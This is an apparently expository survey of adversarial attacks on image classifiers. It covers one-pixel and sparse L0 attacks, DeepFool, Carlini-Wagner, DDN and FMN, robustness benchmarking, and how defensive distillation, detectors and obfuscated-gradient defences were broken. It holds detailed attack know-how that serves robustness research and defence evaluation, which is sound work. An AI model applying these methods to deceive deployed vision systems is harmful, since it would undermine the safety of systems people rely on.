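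Each guess consists of the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random guesses. In every round it makes 400 new ones, each by adding half the difference between two existing guesses to a third. It tries each new guess on the network and keeps it if it gives the target class a higher probability than the guess it would replace. The attack stops after at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 trials. It needs only the network's output probabilities, so it works as a black-box attack.

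The table shows how often one pixel was enough to cause any wrong answer on three small convolutional networks.

| Network | Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 | Kaggle version, random pixels | Original CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the average of the first column, 68.36%, and Akhtar and Mian quote a figure of 70.97%. The last column is a better guide, because the Kaggle test set includes blurred, rotated and damaged pictures, and the experiment did not exclude those that the networks had already misclassified. On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only pictures that the networks had classified correctly, and about two thirds to three quarters of them withstood the attack. On 150 ImageNet photographs, changing one pixel changed AlexNet's prediction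 16% of the time, with an average confidence of only 23% in the wrong label. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate against AllConv on the Kaggle pictures substantially, to 86.5%.

Su and colleagues suggested that their results weaken the linear explanation of adversarial examples, in which many small changes add up, because their attack can succeed by changing one pixel. The evidence for this is thin, because the linear explanation concerns changes too small to matter individually, and on the three small networks the pixels moved by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255 in each colour. If the score is steep enough in one direction, a change that large can cross the decision boundary whether or not the linear explanation is correct.

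### Searching within a pixel budget

Projected gradient descent, the standard attack under the other distances, works badly under an L0 budget. Suppose the budget is 20 pixels and two altered pictures each change 20, with none in common. The picture halfway between them changes 40 and exceeds the budget. An attack that takes a gradient step on all the pixels and then keeps only the 20 largest changes discards most of the step, and it often gets stuck. The gradient also predicts the effect of a small change, while an L0 attacker usually moves a pixel across its whole range.

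*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) avoided both problems by not using the gradient. The attack picks a set of pixels at random and gives each an extreme colour, with red, green and blue each at 0 or 1. It then repeatedly swaps some of the pixels for others, keeping a swap only if it reduces the correct label's lead over the next most likely label. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. The table gives the error rates of two ImageNet networks when an attacker can change 50 of a photograph's 50,176 pixels. These rates include photographs that the networks misclassify without any attack.

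| Attack | Access to gradients | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified JSMA | yes | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| PGD adapted to L0 | yes | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Sparse-RS | no | 98.2% | 95.8% |

The simplified JSMA uses the loss gradient and does not search over pairs of pixels, so the comparison is not a fair test of the original, which could not have run. It is still striking that a blind search beat two attacks with full access to the model.

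Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, found a better way to use gradients. They wrote the perturbation as the product of a set of colour changes for every pixel and a mask that is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. The attack updates the colour changes with ordinary sign steps. For the mask, it keeps a continuous score for each pixel, adjusts the scores by gradient ascent and sets the mask to 1 for the highest-scoring pixels. If the mask stays the same for three consecutive steps, the attack starts again with random scores. Zhong and Liu combined two versions of this attack with Sparse-RS in a standard test called sparse-AutoAttack, in which a picture counts as broken if any of the three succeeds.

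In the same year, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, looked for the smallest number of changes instead of fixing a budget. L0 distance has no useful gradient, because a value counts as changed whether it moves by a little or a lot. They replaced it with a smooth approximation in which a change of size d counts as

d² / (d² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, almost a full unit, while a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack minimises the sum of these counts together with a loss, and resets the smallest changes to zero after each step. Against an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18, it changed a median of 5 colour values out of 150,528, counting pictures that the network already misclassified as needing no changes.

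In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing a whole pixel. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predictions were almost useless. The sign of the gradient was more useful. A pixel has eight extreme colours, and choosing by the sign found the best one 26% to 36% of the time on the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 12.5% by chance.

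The paper's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), therefore uses the gradient only to guide which changes it tries. It draws pixels to add and drop at random, favouring those the gradient indicates, and uses the gradient's sign to set the new colours. It then runs the network on the new picture and keeps the change only if the correct label's lead has shrunk. This check matters more than any other part of the method. When the attack accepted every proposed change, as JSMA does, the share of pictures that survived rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

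GRS beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one point of it in 17 of 18 main tests, and its improvement was statistically significant in eight of them. It needed 3 units of computation per picture, while sparse-AutoAttack needs up to 7. GRS also did far better than σ-zero on CIFAR-10, which is surprising because Cinà and colleagues had reported that σ-zero beat the components of sparse-AutoAttack in 17 of 18 comparisons. Those comparisons used a tenth as many steps and counted colour values instead of pixels, which may explain much of the difference.

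### What a pixel budget measures

A single bright dot and a faint change to every pixel can have about the same L2 distance from the original image, but their L0 distances are very different. L0 tests also cover images that the usual L2 tests leave out. For example, turning one CIFAR-10 pixel from black to white produces an L2 distance of 1.73, well over the 0.5 that *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) lists as the common L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

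Small L0 budgets describe attackers who can reach only part of an input but can alter that part freely. Zhong and Liu give broken pixels on a screen and stickers on a road sign as examples. Croce and colleagues add malware and text, where an attacker can change only a few features. Language researchers later used the Jacobian to choose which words to replace.

L0 distance ignores the size of each change. A pixel that moves by one grey level counts as much as one that goes from black to white, so slightly brightening every pixel gives the largest possible distance. It also ignores where the changed pixels are. Twenty scattered pixels count the same as a solid patch of twenty, though a patch is much easier to print and stick on something. To account for position, Zhong and Liu extended their attack to count rows, columns or patches instead of pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse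 Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers a similar choice between single values, pixels and groups.

Robustness under one distance metric transfers poorly to another. Zhong and Liu ran sparse-AutoAttack with a budget of 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 networks trained on different kinds of adversarial images. The table shows the most robust network for each kind of training.

| Distance used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
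|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 84.6% | 6.7% |
| L2 | 91.8% | 14.1% |
| L1 (the sum of all the changes) | 80.7% | 16.9% |
| L0 | 89.8% | 61.7% |

Training against the other distances helped a little. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) likewise found that attacks generally changed more pixels on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. But only the network trained on few-pixel attacks kept most of its accuracy, and GRS has since reduced that accuracy to 58.0% on a sample of 2,000 test pictures.

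## Attacks that search for the smallest change

Projected gradient descent tests whether a network fails for perturbations within a given size limit. The attacks in this section look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as Szegedy's group did in 2013. The length of that perturbation measures how robust the network is at that image. DeepFool was much faster than the 2013 attack, and the Carlini-Wagner attacks found much shorter perturbations but needed a lot of computing time. Researchers have since tried to make attacks that are both fast and accurate.

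### The step to a straight boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a classifier that has two classes and a linear score, f(x) = w · x + b. The sign of the score decides the label, so the decision boundary is where the score is zero. A perturbation r changes the score by w · r, and it reaches the boundary when w · r = −f(x). Any part of r at right angles to w adds length without changing the score, so the shortest r points along w. Writing r as a multiple of w and solving for the multiple gives

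r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

The length of this step is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. For example, if w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and an image has a score of 10, then r = −10 · (3, 4) / 25 = (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. The score falls by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, to zero.

Under L-infinity distance, the shortest step changes every value by the same amount, which is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, this is 10/7 ≈ 1.43, smaller than the largest change of 1.6 above, but the step's L2 length is slightly greater, at 2.02.

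A deep network's score is not linear, so DeepFool replaces it with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to the nearest point where that approximation is zero, and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes. This is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. Suppose the score is x² − 1 for a single number x, and the attack starts at x = 3. The steps lead to 1.67, 1.13 and 1.008. They approach the boundary at 1 without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end, which here moves x across the boundary to 0.97.

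With many classes, the current label has a boundary with each of the others. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the current label's lead in score by the length of the difference between the gradients of the two labels' scores, then steps towards the nearest boundary. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 4 with a gradient difference of length 2, and leads "ostrich" by 6 with a gradient difference of length 6. The estimated distances are 2 and 1, so DeepFool steps towards "ostrich" even though "cat" has the second-highest score. DeepFool is untargeted because it moves towards whichever label is nearest.

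It usually needed fewer than three steps. The table shows the perturbation's average L2 length as a percentage of the image's, and the time per image.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | 2013 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20%, 0.11 s | 100%, 0.02 s | 25%, over 4 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3%, 1.1 s | 12%, 0.18 s | 2.4%, over 50 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19%, 0.8 s | 4.7%, 0.08 s | not reported |

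The comparison with FGSM is a bit unfair because FGSM had to use one budget for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, and is designed for L-infinity distance. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured L-infinity distance instead, DeepFool's advantage on the two smaller networks in the table fell from about fivefold to about threefold. The comparison with the 2013 attack is more informative, since both attacks minimise L2 distance. DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations in a small fraction of the time.

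The DeepFool paper also showed why measuring the smallest change accurately matters. After a CIFAR-10 network was trained further on FGSM images, measurements with FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest route from the current image to the approximate boundary, but the search has no mechanism for moving back towards the original image, and it stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the image.

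### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner accepted a slower search in return for shorter perturbations. They wanted to break a defence called defensive distillation (covered in the next section), but they also tested their attacks on ordinary networks. Their L2 attack is targeted and solves a penalty problem like the one from 2013:

minimise ‖r‖² + c · M(x + r), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

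M can be any function that is zero or less exactly when the network gives the target label. They compared seven candidates. Three use the raw probabilities, for instance the amount by which the target's probability falls short of one half. Two use the logarithm of the target's probability, and one of these is cross-entropy. The last two use the logits. The candidate they chose is the logit margin:

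M(x′) = max(0, largest other logit − target's logit)

This is the lead that the target still has to make up, and it is zero once the target is ahead.

On MNIST with random targets, the three candidates based on raw probabilities reached the target label in 44% to 55% of attempts, while the other four always reached it. Cross-entropy's perturbations were 25% longer on average than the logit margin's, and those from the other logarithmic candidate were within 3% of the logit margin's. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which seems inconsistent with its perfect success rate.

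Their explanation is that no single value of the constant c suits the whole search when the loss uses raw probabilities. Along the line from a clean image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve. With two classes, if the target's logit is 14 below the other, its probability is about 0.0000008, and raising the logit by one adds a similarly tiny amount. At the boundary, the probability rises about 300,000 times as steeply. A value of c large enough to start the search moving is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the push towards the target label overwhelms the distance term. For one of the raw-probability candidates, the average c was a million. The logit margin falls at a steady rate, so a single value of c can balance the two terms throughout.

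This argument works well for raw probabilities. It also applies to an untargeted attack that tries to raise the cross-entropy of the correct label, because that loss is almost flat when the network is confident. It is less convincing for the cross-entropy of a target label, which is steepest when the target is improbable. A more important difference in that case may be that the logit margin stops contributing to the gradient once the target label scores highest, while cross-entropy can still be lowered by making the network more confident, which takes a larger perturbation.

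### Valid pixels, the constant c and confidence

The attack uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable. Adam has no built-in way to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping the image after each step interferes with the optimiser's memory of earlier steps, and clipping inside the objective can leave a value stranded beyond the limit, where the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variables:

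x + r = ½ (tanh(v) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side stays between 0 and 1 however the optimiser changes v. Setting v = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5 (mid-grey), v = 1 gives 0.88 and v = 3 gives 0.998. Using tanh is not essential, since clipping after each step gave perturbations about 2% shorter with the logit margin and random targets.

Here c multiplies the margin rather than the distance, as it did in the 2013 formula. A small c therefore favours a short perturbation, and the attacker wants roughly the smallest c that still produces the target label. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew longer. The smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the best one 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. The attack looks for this c with a form of binary search,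 raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. In the comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 steps in each, or 200,000 steps for one picture and one target. Like PGD, the attack can also use random restarts.

The basic attack stops just across the boundary, where the target label is barely the most probable. An attacker who wants a more confident mistake can replace the 0 in the margin with −κ (kappa), so that the objective keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ. With κ = 20, the target ends up almost 500 million times as probable as its nearest rival. Such images are further from the original but transfer better to other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of images that also fooled the other network rose steadily as κ went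 from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

An image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker has to round the result. Rounding hardly matters for FGSM with a budget of 0.1, but it matters a lot for this attack, whose average L2 distance on untargeted ImageNet pictures was 0.32. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of a 299-by-299 colour picture, that would be about a sixth of a grey level per value, and rounding would erase it. When rounding stops an image from being adversarial, the attack repairs it by adjusting one pixel value at a time to a neighbouring whole number. The repair never failed, and all the distances Carlini and Wagner report are for images that remained adversarial after rounding.

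### Versions for L0 and L-infinity

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels, starting with all of them. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of the objective at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed to the wrong label. It fixes the pixel with the lowest estimate at its original value and runs again, starting from the previous solution to save time. When the L2 attack can no longer reach the target, the remaining pixels are the result. JSMA instead starts with an empty set and adds pixels. Fixing the pixel with the smallest change, without using the gradient, is simpler but led to 1.5 times as many altered pixels in the final images.

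L-infinity distance causes a different problem, because it depends only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. A penalty on the maximum reduces only the first change, so the next step may make the second one larger, and the two can keep swapping places indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, by the amount of the excess, so that all the large changes shrink together. The threshold starts at 1. The attack lowers it by 10% whenever all the changes fit below it, and stops when they no longer fit.

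### Results on undefended networks

The table shows average distances for random target labels, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. The averages cover successful attempts only.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA on probabilities | 45 | 110 | failed |
| L0 | JSMA on logits | 56 | 58 | failed |
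| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Basic iterative method | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The improvement is largest under L0, where the attack needed about a third as many pixels as JSMA on MNIST. FGSM is a poor targeted attack even when the attacker tries every perturbation size. On ImageNet it reached a random target class 2% of the time and never reached the least likely class, because a single step in a straight line seldom ends in the region of one particular class out of a thousand.

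Under L-infinity, the basic iterative method came close to the Carlini-Wagner attack and beat it in one comparison. When the attacker could choose the easiest target for each CIFAR-10 picture, the iterative method needed an average change of 0.0078, against 0.0092 for Carlini-Wagner. The claim in Carlini and Wagner's abstract that their attacks are never worse than earlier ones is therefore not quite right. They also wrote that they could give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages support this for untargeted attacks, at 0.004 or one grey level, but a random target took about one and a half levels and the least likely class about two and a half.

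Papernot's group had used JSMA to alter a completely black picture so that a classifier would label it as each of the ten digits. People could faintly see some of those digits, such as 0, 2, 3 and 5, in the altered pictures, because JSMA changed more than it needed to. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, none of the digits was recognisable.

DeepFool has no targeted version in these tests, so the fair comparison is with untargeted attacks. On ImageNet, its average L2 distance was 0.91, against 0.32 for Carlini-Wagner. Two years later, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran both attacks on the same type of network, Inception v3, and DeepFool had the smaller distance, 0.38 against 0.47. The two papers used different implementations and images, so it is hard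 to say which result is the better guide for ImageNet. On MNIST, both papers found that DeepFool's perturbations were considerably larger than Carlini-Wagner's, and in the later test DeepFool failed on a quarter of the digits.

Carlini and Wagner estimated that the L2 and L-infinity versions of their attack were 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier attacks, though none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per picture. That delay matters little to an attacker with one picture, but it is a serious obstacle to testing a network on thousands of pictures or producing new adversarial images at every step of training.

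### Getting rid of the constant

Most of the time goes on finding c. Rony's group found that the best value on MNIST varied from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no single value suits every image. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no such constant. It keeps a current length for the perturbation and repeats three operations:

1. Take a step along the gradient of the loss, which changes the perturbation's direction.
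2. Reduce the length by 5% if the image already fooled the network, or increase it by 5% if it did not.
3. Rescale the perturbation to the new length and round the pixels.

If a perturbation of length 1 fools the network, the search shortens it to 0.95. If the shorter perturbation fails, the next length is 0.9975. The search therefore crosses the decision boundary repeatedly as it moves gradually closer to the original image. A hundred consecutive reductions from a length of 1 are enough to reach the smallest change an image file can record. The table shows untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

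| Attack | Gradients per picture | Total time | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, full search | 21,309 | 35.5 hours | 0.469 |
| Carlini-Wagner, one value of c, at most 100 steps | 48 | 5 minutes | 0.986 |
| DeepFool | 41 | not reported | 0.380 (98.5% success) |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 10 minutes | 0.383 (99.6% success) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1.6 hours | 0.362 |

On MNIST, the full Carlini-Wagner search still found the smallest perturbations, but DDN came within 5% of their size with 100 gradient computations instead of 54,007. DDN also placed first for untargeted attacks in a 2018 competition where entrants could not see the target models.

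Other researchers improved on DeepFool's geometry. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* introduced the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which also approximates the boundary with a straight one. FAB finds the points on that straight boundary nearest to the current image and to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two. The point nearest to the original gets a weight of at most 0.1, which is enough to stop the search from drifting away from the original. DeepFool stops when it finds an adversarial image, but FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original and continues searching. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) likewise reached the boundary quickly and then shortened the perturbation while moving along it.

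FAB needs no step size, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect it, which protects it from one kind of gradient masking. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss, PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 90.2%, because the logits were so large that the gradient vanished. Dividing the logits by a million, which does not change the predicted labels, reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any adjustment. However, FAB needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes, so on ImageNet it considers only a few likely labels.

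DDN works only for L2 distance. At each step it rescales the perturbation to exactly the current target length, which leaves little room to explore when only a few pixels may change. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) treats that length as an upper limit instead. Its fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) takes a gradient step on the logit margin and shortens the perturbation only if it exceeds the limit, so it also works for L0, L1 and L-infinity. Until FMN finds an adversarial image, it sets the limit using DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary. After that, it lowers or raises the limit by ever smaller percentages. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a later variant that starts with no limit so that it can explore freely in the first steps.

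FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps. Its advantage was largest under L1 distance. With the same settings for every picture, its median distance on a robust MNIST network was 4.18, while FAB's was 225.7. Under L2, it did about as well as DDN, but it did worse on one MNIST network with flat, noisy gradients (0.94 against DDN's 0.79, with settings tuned for each picture).

All such rankings may be unreliable. *AttackBench* (2024) notes that each new attack appears to beat its predecessors in its own paper, but the papers use different settings and allow different amounts of computation. It also found flaws in published code that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. The contradictory results for DeepFool show how much these problems can matter. *AttackBench* gives every attack the same maximum number of passes through the network and measures how close each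 one comes to the best solution.

### What the distances tell an evaluator

Suppose an attack finds smallest distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 for five pictures. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could fool the network on two of them, so the network's robust accuracy is 60%. With a budget of 1, it is 20%. One run therefore gives the robust accuracy at every budget, as a curve that falls from the network's clean accuracy to zero. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each point on that curve. Measuring five budgets on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures took almost nine hours with PGD and under three and a half with FAB, each using 100 restarts. PGD could save some of that time by skipping pictures it had already broken at a smaller budget.

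Each distance is only an upper bound, because a better search might find a shorter perturbation. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Rony's group tested the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained to resist PGD. At an L2 budget of 1.5, its robust accuracy was 93.1% when they used DeepFool alone, but 67.3% when they took the shortest perturbation found by any of three attacks.

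The obvious remedy is to combine several attacks, as AutoAttack does. AutoAttack includes FAB, but it reports accuracy at a single budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built sets of attacks that measure the whole curve of accuracy against budget. They started with seven attacks, including DDN, FMN and a version of Auto-PGD they had adapted to search for the smallest distance. A program then divided a fixed number of passes through the network among the attacks, at each stage choosing the addition that brought the most improvement per pass. The researchers built the sets using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

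None of the resulting L2 sets included DDN. They relied partly on two attacks that reuse the penalty from 2013 and adjust its weight during the search, instead of requiring a separate run for each weight. FMN remained in the sets for L0, L1 and L-infinity.

With 12,000 passes per picture, these sets came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known curve on all 13 networks under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. For this comparison, Scionis's group had to run AutoAttack at ten budgets and draw straight lines between the results. At AutoAttack's usual budget, the new sets lowered L2 robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points under L-infinity, so it remains a good choice for anyone who needs only L-infinity robust accuracy at that budget.

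Comparing defences by their robust accuracy at a single attack budget can mislead. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against L-infinity attacks and the other against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the first had a robust accuracy of 70.3% and the second 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reversed, and measured over the whole curve of accuracy against budget, the second network was slightly ahead. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking as the L2 budget varied.

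A full curve can also save work, because further searching can only lower it. If a quick test already puts a new defence below an established one at every budget, the evaluator can reject the new defence without running the longer test. A high curve is less conclusive than a low one, because every attack in these sets follows gradients, and a network that hides its gradients could look more robust than it is.

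## Defences that failed and the tests that exposed them

A defence can make a network look robust by depriving attackers of a useful gradient. The best-known example is defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that it cut the success rate of a saliency-map attack on MNIST from about 95% to under 0.5%. A year later, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with attacks that succeeded on every picture they tried. Dozens of later defences failed in much the same way, and researchers gradually changed how they test new ones.

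### How defensive distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to compress networks. A large network labels the training pictures with its own probabilities, and a smaller network learns from those labels. A badly written 7 might get the label "60% 7, 40% 1", which carries more information than "7" alone. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size because they wanted to make the second one more robust.

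The method adds a constant T, called the temperature, to the softmax function:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. At T = 100, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, instead of the usual 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
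2. Run it on the training pictures at the same T, and record its probabilities as new labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the new labels, again at T.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify pictures.

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities change more slowly as the pixels change. Papernot's group thought the second network's weights would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1.

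The attack was run on 100 pictures from each data set, targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn and changing at most 112 values per picture. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean pictures changed by less than 1.4 points. At T = 100, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. The group took these gradients as evidence that the network was smoother. A follow-up note, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

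### Why the attacks stalled

Distillation at a high temperature makes a network's logits larger, but the argument for the defence relied on them staying the same. Training pushes a network to give the right class a probability close to 1. If the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can still do this by making its logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

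Once T is back at 1, the softmax receives these huge logits undivided. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 5 higher. The other class has a probability of 0.0067, and narrowing the lead by 1 raises this to 0.018, so an attacker can tell which changes help. If the lead is 500, the other class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so both the probability and its gradient are rounded to zero. An attack that relies on this gradient cannot tell how to change the image, even if an adversarial image is very close by.

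The remedy is to divide the logits by T before applying the softmax, which turns the lead of 500 back into 5 and leaves every label unchanged. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added this step to the saliency-map attack and simplified its rule for choosing pixels. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached the target label 96.4% of the time and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed more pixels. Because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, this doesn't prove that distillation made the network weaker, but it is hard to see any benefit.

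Their optimisation attacks avoid the rounding problem by working on the logits, and they reached the target label 100% of the time under all three distances. The table shows the average distances for random target labels.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

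Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L-infinity distances nearly doubled. The attacker's changes were still very small, though, since an L2 distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by less than three grey levels.

Raising the distillation temperature had no effect on the L2 distance between original and adversarial MNIST images (the correlation was −0.05), although it made the saliency-map attack fail more often. An attacker could also attack the distilled network without using its gradients. Adversarial images made on an ordinary network fooled the distilled one almost every time, provided the ordinary network misclassified them with high confidence.

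Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T restores FGSM's gradient, but the attack still fails against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Akhtar and Mian note that Papernot's group later extended defensive distillation to deal with its numerical instabilities.

### Detectors

Classifying adversarial images correctly was so hard that several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and showed that an attacker who knew their parameters could defeat all ten.

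Metzen and colleagues built a detector, a small network that took the inner-layer activations of a CIFAR-10 classifier as input. It caught 99% of images made with FGSM or JSMA. Carlini and Wagner tested the approach with their own L2 attack, without trying to evade the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the attack images and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary ones.

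They then attacked the classifier and the detector together, by treating "adversarial" as an extra class with the score

(D + 1) × the highest ordinary logit

where D is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags a picture. If the highest logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. Any image that the combined classifier assigns to an ordinary class has therefore evaded the detector, so the usual attack can search for one. The average L2 distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes remained invisible.

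Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial digits varied in directions where real digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of MNIST images, which is nearly always black but which attacks usually brighten slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

A detector by Feinman and colleagues was harder to beat. It ran each picture through the network many times with random units switched off, and rejected pictures whose predictions varied too much. The detector still caught 60% of the images made by the extra-class attack, because the variation depended on probabilities, which gave the search a poor gradient. Carlini and Wagner had to design another loss to beat it. A tester who stopped after the first attack might have declared the detector robust. Overall, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little,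 and two helped only on simple data sets.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, most researchers were testing new defences with iterative attacks, and several defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine from that year's ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven owed their results to obfuscated gradients, which is the group's term for gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. They broke six completely and one partially. There are three types:

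| Type | Cause | Examples | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | an operation with no useful derivative, or numerical errors | JPEG compression, thermometer encoding | approximate the operation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic | random changes to the picture or network during use | random resizing, random removal of units | average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | a long chain of network computations | PixelDefend, Defense-GAN | approximate the chain, or search over different variables |

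Each type can be recognised from the gradient. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, a stochastic one changes when the attacker recomputes it for the same image, and one calculated through a very long chain of computations is close to zero or enormous.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs in test results that can appear with any of the types. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one. Random sampling may find adversarial images that a gradient attack missed. A larger budget may fail to increase the attack's success. Even an unlimited budget may leave some pictures correctly classified, which should be impossible because the attacker could replace every picture with the same grey square.

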